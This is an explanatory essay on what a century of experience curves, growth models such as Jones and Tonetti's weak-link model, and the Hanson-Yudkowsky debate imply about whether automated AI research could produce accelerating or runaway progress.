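# What a century of experience curves implies for automated AI research feedback loops

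## Experience curves, and why they matter to AI research

An experience curve relates a product's unit cost to the total number of units ever made. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by about the same percentage each time that total doubles. Aircraft engineers described the pattern between the world wars, and economists, consultants and energy planners have since fitted such curves to products ranging from ships to solar panels.

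Experience curves have recently entered arguments about artificial intelligence. AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI. If they come to do nearly all of it, each generation could help build a better one, which might build its own successor even sooner. Some forecasters expect progress to accelerate in this way with no further human effort. Machine tools, semiconductors and industrial robots also helped make their own successors. Their makers left long records of cost and output, so we can study how this feedback played out in earlier technologies.

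### Wright's airplanes

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the founding paper on experience curves, "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", in 1936. He had been studying the subject since 1922, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), a survey written at the US Air Force's graduate school. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) notes that military buyers and schedulers were using similar ideas at least a decade before Wright's paper appeared.

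Wright plotted cost, or one of its components, against the airplane's number in the production sequence. Cost dropped steeply over the early airplanes and then more and more gently. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve became a straight line. He had little data. Mishina points out in *Learning by New Experiences* that one of Wright's series stopped short of 150 airplanes and another short of 40.

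Wright had several explanations. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes disrupted their work. The factory spread the time for setting up machines over more airplanes. Better tooling and standard procedures also let less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that Adam Smith gave a similar list in 1776 to explain the productivity of a pin factory, but Smith was writing about the size of the operation and did not mention accumulated experience. Later researchers had to test separately whether experience itself lowers costs.

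The best-documented case came a few years after the paper, at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 heavy bomber during the Second World War. Mishina reconstructed the plant's record from an Army Air Forces study. The five airplanes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each for the airframe, excluding engines and armament. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. A curve fitted to the whole run gives a 27.9 percent drop in labor hours for each doubling of total output. The fit is loose in places. Hours rose again to 21,357 in December 1944, when Boeing was winding production down, even though total output was still growing. The government's price for a B-17 fell by only 40 percent, from $242,200 to $144,824, partly because materials made up most of an airplane's cost and partly because the later bombers were better.

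### The formula

Wright's law is the claim that an experience curve is a power law:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, n is the total number made so far, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the total goes from one unit to two or from one million to two million. The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b).

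Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20 percent, roughly the figure the economist Clancy gives for solar panels in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*. Each doubling reduces the cost to 80 percent of its previous level, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the costs are as follows.

| Doublings of total output | Units made so far | Cost of the latest unit |
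|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100.00 |
| 1 | 2 | $80.00 |
| 5 | 32 | $32.77 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $10.74 |

Small differences in the learning rate compound into large differences in cost. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1984 survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5 and 40 percent. Ten doublings would bring the $100 product down to about $60 at a 5 percent learning rate, and to about 60 cents at 40 percent. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a learning rate near zero, because their costs show no significant long-run decline.

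Older texts name the curve by the percentage of cost that remains after a doubling, so a 20 percent learning rate becomes an "80 percent curve". According to dos Reis in *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, this was the most popular curve from 1930 to 1950. Sources disagree about what Wright's formula originally described. Mishina reads it as the cost of the Nth airplane, while Colasuonno and dos Reis read it as the average labor over all airplanes built so far. The choice changes the height of the line much more than its slope. With b at 0.32, the average settles at about one and a half times the cost of the latest unit, and from then on both fall at the same rate.

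At a steady rate of production, each doubling of total output takes longer than the last. A factory that makes one unit a day completes its first ten doublings in less than three years, but the eleventh takes almost three more years and the twelfth nearly six. Wright's law therefore implies that cost falls more and more slowly when production is steady. Cost can fall at a constant yearly rate only if total output grows exponentially, and the decline can speed up only if the growth rate of output or the learning rate rises.

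### From the factory floor to economics and business

Wright's finding could fill a gap in the economics of the 1950s. Robert Solow and others had shown that the accumulation of machines and buildings could not account for the growth of the previous two centuries. Technological progress had to explain the rest, but their models treated it as something that arrived with the passage of time. Kenneth Arrow objected to this in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He wrote that projecting a trend is "basically a confession of ignorance", and it also gives a government nothing to act on.

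Arrow proposed that people learn by producing, so that economic activity itself generates progress, and he cited Wright's airframes as evidence. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, gives the version Arrow used, in which labor hours per airframe fall with the cube root of the number built. That makes b one third and the learning rate about 21 percent, close to the example above. But Arrow also concluded from psychology that people learn by solving new problems and stop learning when they only repeat old ones. He measured experience by total investment because workers who keep receiving new machines keep meeting new problems. On this view, workers who kept making an identical product on identical equipment would eventually have nothing left to learn.

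The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, brought the idea into business. Its founder, Bruce Henderson, recalled in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that an early client in a process industry kept cutting its costs but remained a marginal competitor, apparently because larger rivals were further along the same curve. Evidence from semiconductors in 1966 convinced the firm. Its consultants compared price data from an industry association with the total volume the industry had produced. Some prices held steady for long periods and then dropped steeply. Others, adjusted for inflation, fell from the start by about 25 percent each time that volume doubled.

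Henderson chose the name "experience curve" to distinguish it from the older learning curve, which covered only direct labor costs and which he said fell 10 to 15 percent with each doubling of output. The experience curve was supposed to cover all costs. According to BCG's later summary of the theory, unit costs would typically fall by 20 to 30 percent, after inflation, each time accumulated volume doubled. This implied that the company with the most accumulated output should have the lowest costs, so a firm might sensibly give up early profit to win market share.

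Henderson thought the effect was visible in every business and every element of cost, and that it continued without limit. That claim was too strong, given the record of minerals and fuels. Thompson, whose criticism goes further, accepts that the link between unit cost and total output is among the best-documented regularities in economics, but argues that direct evidence of organizations learning from experience has never been strong enough to justify the strategic weight consultants put on it.

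### Output against time

Many people know technological progress through Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law relates progress to time, whereas Wright's law relates it to total output. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains why.

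They gathered data on 51 products and technologies and used a few years of past data, usually six, to forecast costs in later years that had already passed. They made one forecast with the experience curve and another by assuming that cost would keep falling at a steady yearly rate, which they name after Moore although it applies to any technology. When they compared the forecasts with the real costs, the two methods did about equally well, even though the experience curve was given the industry's actual future production.

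Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost equals the exponent b times the yearly growth in the logarithm of total output. If total output grows at a constant rate, cost also falls at a constant rate. For example, if total output doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent every two years, or about 10.6 percent a year. No amount of data from that period could show whether output or time was responsible.

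Wright's law and the time trend give different forecasts when growth in output speeds up or slows down. If orders fall so far that cumulative output takes ten years to double, Wright's law gives a 20 percent fall in cost over the decade, while the time trend gives 67 percent. If orders surge and cumulative output doubles every year, Wright's law gives a fall of 20 percent a year, while the time trend still gives 67 percent over a decade. Lafond and colleagues conclude that a time trend is just as good for forecasting business as usual. The experience curve is more useful for judging what a policy would do, provided that experience causes the fall in cost.

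AI raises the same difficulty. Charts of AI progress usually plot capability against the date, over years in which developers also increased their staff, spending and computing power. The trend can be extended as long as those inputs keep growing as before. Automated research would abruptly change how fast one of those inputs grows, and a trend over time doesn't show how progress would respond.

### Production curves and research curves

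An experience curve relates the cost of a product to how many units people have made. It is easy to confuse with a research curve, which relates the quality or efficiency of a technology to how much work people have put into improving it. Analyzing feedback loops in automated AI research requires a research curve.

The B-17 bomber improved first in design and then in manufacturing. Boeing built 134 of them before it settled on a basic design, and its engineers kept raising the cruising speed and altitude during that period, so these gains needed hardly any production. Boeing then built 6,847 airplanes of the production version. Their speed and altitude stayed the same, while labor per airframe fell by almost nine tenths at its lowest point. Funk and Magee (2015), cited by Lafond and colleagues, reported that other technologies have also improved a good deal while production experience barely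 accumulated.

Claims about automated AI research concern the research curve, because they predict that AI systems will find better designs and training methods. They don't predict a takeoff from making copies of the same model more efficiently, since copying a finished model costs next to nothing. One measure of success is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of AI capability. The relevant number is how much this efficiency improves when research effort doubles. A learning rate from an aircraft plant or a solar factory can't be used in its place, because the two rates come from curves that plot different quantities on both axes.

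Experience curves still bear on the question, partly because much of the progress they record came from research. Colasuonno preferred the name "progress curve" because engineering changes, management innovations and simpler ways of working all lowered labor hours alongside workers' growing skill, and nobody could say how much each had contributed. Lafond and colleagues also cite a possibility that Sinclair and others raised in 2000, that companies with growing output expect to sell more, so they invest more in research, which lowers costs. A long experience curve may therefore be an imprecise record of a research curve. For old industries, the experience curve is often the better record, because firms tracked output and costs more carefully than hours spent on research.

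AI research also depends on chips, data centers and electric power, and their prices affect how many experiments a laboratory can afford. The history of coal power shows how an input that does not improve can limit how far costs fall. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, broke down the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The earliest plants turned less than 3 percent of the energy in coal into electricity. Efficiency rose more than tenfold over about eighty years, then stayed at 32 to 34 percent. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-term trend. As the technology improved, the cost of fuel became a floor under the total cost, and McNerney and colleagues expected that even much cheaper power plants would not bring the cost of electricity far below it.

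If half the cost of the $100 product in the earlier example follows a 20 percent learning rate and the other half, for a raw material, stays at $50, the product costs about $55 after ten doublings instead of $10.74. Further learning could save at most about another $5. A bottleneck is an input that limits total output however plentiful the other inputs become, and in a price series it appears as a cost floor.

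### Loops, closed loops and runaway growth

Every experience curve involves a kind of feedback. Lower costs attract buyers and investors, whose orders add to total output, which lowers costs again. Way and colleagues show that this can make it better to put most of a budget into one technology than to split it evenly between two. But the feedback works through the market, and it operates just as well for products that play no part in their own manufacture, such as bombers.

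A feedback loop, in the sense that matters for AI, occurs when a technology's output is used to improve or produce that same technology. For example, a carpenter can use a workbench to build a sturdier workbench, lathes can cut parts for other lathes, and engineers can design the next generation of chips with software that runs on current computers. All of these loops also use people and materials from outside the loop.

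A closed loop is a feedback loop in which the technology supplies every input that limits its own improvement or production. For example, a wheat farmer might have more land, rain and labor than she can use, but too little seed. Each harvest provides seed for a larger planting, so the wheat supplies the only input that limits its production. Once she has planted all her land, land becomes the limit. Wheat cannot supply land, so the loop is no longer closed, even though the seed works as well as before.

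Runaway growth is growth whose rate keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as human labor, stay fixed. A savings account that pays 5 percent a year doubles about every fourteen years, which is exponential growth but not runaway growth, because the rate never changes. If the bank instead doubled the interest rate each time the balance doubled, the first doubling would take about fourteen years, the next about seven and the one after that less than four, with no new deposits. The farmer's wheat grows like the ordinary account as long as each seed yields the same number of new ones, so a closed loop can grow exponentially without running away. Whether it runs away depends on how large the gain from each round is compared with the growing difficulty of the next.

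The historical question is whether technologies that were used in their own production improved faster as a result, and the question about AI is whether its research would behave the same way. Evidence of such a speedup would be a yearly rate of improvement that kept rising while the number of people doing the work did not. A long fall in cost is not enough, because it can happen at a steady rate. With a 20 percent learning rate and cumulative output doubling every two years, a product becomes 89 percent cheaper in twenty years while the yearly rate of decline stays constant.

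## The case that history points to gradual acceleration

Many economists who study growth expect AI to speed up economic growth gradually, over decades. They accept that AI may improve very quickly and will help improve itself. They doubt a sudden takeoff because earlier technologies also helped people invent and build better ones, yet the economy as a whole kept growing at about the same pace.

### Steady growth through 150 years of new tools

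Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, has set out the argument most fully. His talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), starts from the fact that machines have been taking over human work since the Industrial Revolution, first with textile looms and steam engines and then with electric power. Some of these machines also did part of the work of invention. In a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that many of the great innovations made research itself more productive, for example through better scientific instruments.

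His second premise is that none of this changed the long-run growth rate. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Jones's explanation is that ideas get harder to find. An economy with only the steam engine would soon have run into diminishing returns, so each big new idea may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. On this reading, tools contributed a great deal to growth, and AI could be the next technology that keeps it from slowing.

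The third premise is that when one input becomes cheap, the inputs that are still scarce limit how fast output grows. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

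The steady 2 percent is good evidence against runaway growth in the past. Growth did not rise even though the population, and with it the supply of potential inventors, was increasing. But the record covers one country over a century and a half, and it begins after the Industrial Revolution, during which growth did speed up.

### Hanson's toolmakers

The economist Robin Hanson looked further back in two blog posts from November 2008, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In "Fund UberTool?" he wrote that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relations can form cycles. When a cycle is short and the aid is strong, a set of tools may improve together very quickly, which Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. He wrote that most storms soon run out, and that no more than three in human history had a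 large and lasting effect on world growth.

He then asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool planned to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

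"Engelbart as UberTool?" describes the closest real case Hanson knew. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and he led a team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse they had ever seen. Engelbart had understood the century's most powerful invention earlier than almost anyone, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team's members radically productive, even at improving the tools.

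Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped Engelbart, even if he had traveled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate among a large community of builders and users. If that is right, a group that works in secret misses most of the improvements it needs. Hanson added in a later post that winners gained a smaller advantage over others in the transitions to farming and industry than in earlier ones, mainly because information leaked more easily between competitors.

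Engelbart's failure is a weak test, because his team may have lost its funding for reasons unrelated to feedback. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, suggested that the group had lacked business sense, and another recalled that it had expected people to give up the standard keyboard for a one-handed one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who debated Hanson, thought the team's work had not improved its own abilities enough. Hanson's argument also concerns whether one group can outpace everyone else. A feedback loop spread across thousands of firms could still speed up the whole economy, and he granted that this had happened a few times.

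### The weak-link model

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti, turns the third premise into a mathematical model. In the model, production consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A task that remains scarce is a bottleneck, which economists call a weak link. Michael Kremer's earlier model of this kind, from 1993, is named after the O-ring, the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however good its other parts were.

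The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5. Suppose that software accounts for 2 percent of the economy, roughly its actual share in the United States, and everything else for 98 percent. Output is then

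Y = 1 / (0.02/S + 0.98/R)

where S is the amount of software and R is the amount of everything else. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the software raises output to 1.010, and ten times as much software raises it to 1.018. With infinite software the first term disappears and output is 1/0.98, or about 1.020. The first doubling therefore brings about half of the gain that infinite software would. A commuter whose 100-minute trip includes two minutes in an elevator faces the same limit, since even an instantaneous elevator leaves a trip of 98 minutes.

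For any σ below 1, if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table applies this formula to software and to a third of the economy, Jones and Tonetti's rough figure for all work that people could do remotely on a computer.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinite software (2% of the economy) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (one third) |
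|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

The gain from software is small at every value below 1 that Jones and Tonetti consider, but the gain from cognitive work ranges from modest to enormous, so its size depends heavily on their choice of 0.3. They defend that choice with studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers in general. One review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because firms can also respond by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

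They also cite the share of income that businesses pay for the use of computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. Similarly, in the example above, software's share of the economy drops from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent when software becomes ten times as plentiful, because its price falls faster than its use grows.

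Weak links also matter within a single job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, as Jones (2026) recalls in slides also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

### Where past productivity growth came from

Jones and Tonetti then used the model to work out how much past growth came from automation. They studied growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional workers and machines don't explain. It averaged about 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023.

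They first asked how much of this came from people getting better at their tasks. Output per worker, corrected for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation raises this figure even if nobody's skill improves, because the same workers can concentrate on fewer tasks. By their measure, machines took on 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, that contributes about 2.4 points, slightly more than the whole increase. That leaves at most −0.1 percent a year for human improvement and all other sources combined. The authors doubt that a college graduate today, without a computer, would be much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one from 1950.

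Machines must account for the rest. They received about 35 percent of income over the period, so their productivity at each task must have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's to produce the observed total. Jones and Tonetti also examined five industries, where the gap was never below 3.2 points, and in computer manufacturing it was 9.5. These are minimum figures, provided that firms tend to automate the tasks on which they spend the most labor. Jones and Tonetti justify this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

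The authors estimate that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks would have become cheap, and further improvement would have added almost nothing. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen close to zero. McNerney and colleagues found a similar limit in coal power, where fuel costs kept the cost of electricity from falling much further once plants had become efficient.

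If people don't find new work for a machine, its contribution to growth can shrink even while its cost keeps falling for decades. An experience curve therefore doesn't by itself show that growth is accelerating. The estimate, however, assumes that researchers would have improved machines at the same rate even if they had no prospect of using them on new tasks, which the authors admit is unrealistic.

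A more serious weakness is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search the literature. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could perform, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals. By this method, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

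A language model may have little evidence for estimating how much of a task machines did in 1957, and the results are sensitive to its estimates. If the true pace of automation was half the measured one, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The authors report no lost-growth figure for that case. Their estimates have also changed between drafts. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) put the minimum gap at 5 points, and the authors warn in the March version that their numbers may still change. The precise figure of 87 percent therefore deserves little confidence. Neither the steady growth of income nor the falling income share of computers depends on the language model.

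### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research tasks as well. Research uses a fixed share of the economy's output and produces ideas, which improve machines more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They call this a flywheel. Diminishing returns slow it, because in the model each new idea is harder to find than the last.

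In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible in reality, but in the model it means that growth accelerates without limit. In Jones's slides from May 2026, the second simulation is faster still, with growth reaching 13 percent by 2040.

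Both paths are gradual compared with forecasts of a takeoff within months or a few years. The faster path would still be unlike anything in US economic history. An economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually drops toward 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the authors assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes even in the slow simulation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk the authors gave at Princeton, puts that explosion about two centuries away. In an intermediate case, human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear. All three paths look the same for the next 75 years in the slow simulation, so growth statistics from that period could not show which path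 the economy was on.

For the intermediate case, the paper measures the flywheel's strength with a single number, and growth explodes if that number exceeds 1. It is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, which is very close to the boundary. Under the paper's approximate formula, reaching the boundary would only require machines to take over about 1.75 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, instead of the measured 1.7 percent. Measurements made by a language model can't settle a difference that small. Crossing the boundary would change the distant future far more than the next few decades, because growth accelerates very slowly when the number is near 1.

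### Whether the old pace will hold

Critics of the model mostly accept its account of the past but reject its use as a forecast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the model contains nothing specific to AI and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. All ideas go into one common stock, so the model has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. AI could also change the research process, for instance by helping scientists combine earlier work, and data from the past 40 years or more would not show this.

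Coey also expects companies to aim their research at bottleneck tasks, whereas ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in fixed proportions. This objection is weaker than it first seems, because companies have always had an incentive to automate their most expensive work, and the measured pace of automation already includes the results. His proposal to add digital workers to the model has a similar weakness, since they would remove the drag from slow-growing human labor only if they could do tasks that other machines do badly.

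The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that AI passed a threshold about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect. He expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He says the Jones and Tonetti model should produce roughly this forecast if given his assumptions. Other limits, such as energy, would remain, but human labor would no longer be the main one.

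So the disagreement is largely about how soon machines can do the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a confused patient through the night and rewiring a renovated building. The long record of automation shows how quickly specialized machines spread from task to task, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that can learn most tasks, because no earlier machine could.

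A large break with the past could also make bottlenecks worse. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a critique of a much more optimistic growth forecast, considers a thousandfold increase in remote workers. If the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work were 10, output would rise 300-fold. If it were 0.5, output would rise 1.5- to 3-fold. Economists estimate this elasticity from small historical shifts, and it could fall sharply as remote work became abundant and the remaining tasks proved harder to replace. In that case, even an estimate that fit past data well would overstate the gains.

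Weak links do not guarantee slow growth forever, as Jones and Tonetti's own simulations show. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also produces explosive growth, but through a different mechanism. In its model, data make machines better at the tasks they already do and let them take on new ones. Unlike equipment, data do not wear out. Growth becomes infinite in finite time even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and additional data bring steeply diminishing returns. Before that, the model allows a period in which machines quickly take over a few industries while human labor still dominates the wider economy.

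## The case that past feedback loops were never closed

Forecasts of gradual acceleration rely on a record in which people did the inventing. Steam engines, machine tools and computers helped inventors, but nobody could use them to build a faster brain. Every earlier feedback loop therefore depended on human thought, which the technology could not supply. Some AI theorists conclude that this record of open loops is a poor guide to a closed one.

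### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

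Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his argument remains untested. It also has a gap, because each machine could design a better one while the gains shrink toward zero. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third is 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine in the series will be as much as 22 percent better than the first.

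Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence must bring an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky makes this the central question by asking how much further an AI system improves when it reinvests its gains in better hardware and algorithms.

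Yudkowsky illustrates why the answer matters with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced on average. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron count rose and leveled off. After the last step the average reached 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. An observer who had seen only the earlier readings would have expected the count to level off again. Fermi knew it would not, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky thinks nobody understands how AI improves well enough to make a similar calculation.

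In his view, the economic record resembles those earlier readings. People reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing, but they could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's algorithms. An AI system could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all three.

### Bonds and chips

Yudkowsky had worked out the difference between open and closed loops in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a blog post written during his debate with Hanson. He imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but spends the interest too, so his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his bond holdings grow by 4 percent a year for as long as he continues. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky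 suggests imagining that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000. The windfall raises his future earnings only if he routinely invests part of whatever he receives.

Yudkowsky then applied the same test to Intel, because a commenter named Tim Tyler had argued that Moore's law was already a feedback loop. He guessed that the next doubling, which usually took 18 months, would take about 19 if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998, and about 17 if they had sealed computers from 2018 that revealed nothing about how to build them. On those figures, better computers sped up chip design only slightly, much as one bond adds little to the income of a man with a large salary.

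The guess was probably too low. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together. A former Intel employee then reported that chip design time depended almost proportionally on computing power, but did not claim the same for developing manufacturing processes, which requires many physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily the engineers relied on physics simulations. So the loop seems to have been strong in design and weaker in manufacturing, and people still did the work in both.

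Tyler agreed that the human brain had hardly changed, but objected more broadly that culture and machines had been augmenting human intelligence all along, each improvement helping to produce the next. If he is right, the inventors of 2000 were much more capable than those of 1800, and the historical record contains more feedback than Yudkowsky allows. It still contains no case in which inventors' brains got faster along with their culture and machines.

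### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky's main example in *Sustained Strong Recursion* closes the loop by assuming that Intel's researchers are uploads (human minds running as software) and that they run on the chips Intel's own factories make. In the version of Moore's law he used, computing speed doubles every 18 months. He proposes that each doubling takes 18 months of the researchers' thinking and experimenting time, which for ordinary people is the same as calendar time.

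The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take only 9 months on the calendar. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months. The intervals add up as follows:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

After three years the formula gives infinitely fast computers. If t is calendar time and y is the time the researchers have experienced, then in suitable units

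dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity. This version has the researchers moving to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, so with an 18-month doubling time the end comes after about 26 months. Yudkowsky did not believe in the infinity, since known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time. He also called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic", and thought that it missed the more important possibility of smarter minds.

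Yudkowsky's example needs other assumptions, which together remove every bottleneck in the weak-link model. The rest of the economy also runs on the chips, so investors and customers speed up along with the engineers. Robots let the researchers sense and act as fast as they think. The example also assumes that chips are still far from their physical limits and that the uploads can turn each improvement into faster thought. If experiments or construction were slower than thinking, his equation would have to use the rate at which sensors and robots improve.

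A temporary halt in progress would matter less to uploads running faster than humans. Yudkowsky considers a world in which human engineers would make no progress on chips between 2020 and 2030. The uploads would face the same ten years of fruitless work, but if they were already running at 64 times human speed, they would get through it in about eight weeks of calendar time.

In the comments, Hanson called the model extremely stark and said it left out the usual ingredients of even the simplest growth models. He also pointed out that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop could stall, and said most AI systems that improved themselves would not take off.

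### If each doubling takes more work

The series of 18, 9 and 4.5 months assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of work. If each doubling instead requires 50% more work than the last, the doublings take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and the series ends after 72 months instead of 36. If each requires twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes 18 months. If each requires three times as much, the second doubling takes 27 months and the third more than 40.

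According to Yudkowsky, the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave him a version of this reply in 2001. Kurzweil's chart showed Moore's law continuing at its old pace long after computers had become billions of times as powerful as a brain. When Yudkowsky asked why such machines would not speed it up, Kurzweil suggested that the problems might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at solving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. Moore's law had been steady with human engineers, so faster engineers should speed it up, unless chips suddenly became harder to improve just as AI took over the research.

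This answer is weaker than it looks because the number of human engineers grew, even though they worked at constant speed. Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel's research effort grew exponentially, although more slowly than computing power. A fixed group of engineers would presumably have needed longer and longer for each doubling. The uploads example avoids this problem only because the whole economy runs on the chips, so Intel's hiring and investment also accelerate. An AI company that automated its own research could not be sure that its supply of chips would grow any faster.

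Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how to use history. Hanson favored the outside view, forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details that seem to make the present one special. People who plan a project from its own details are often too optimistic, and he thought theorists could too easily invent abstractions about distant events with no way to check them. We can count the transistors on a chip but can't directly measure how hard the chip is to improve.

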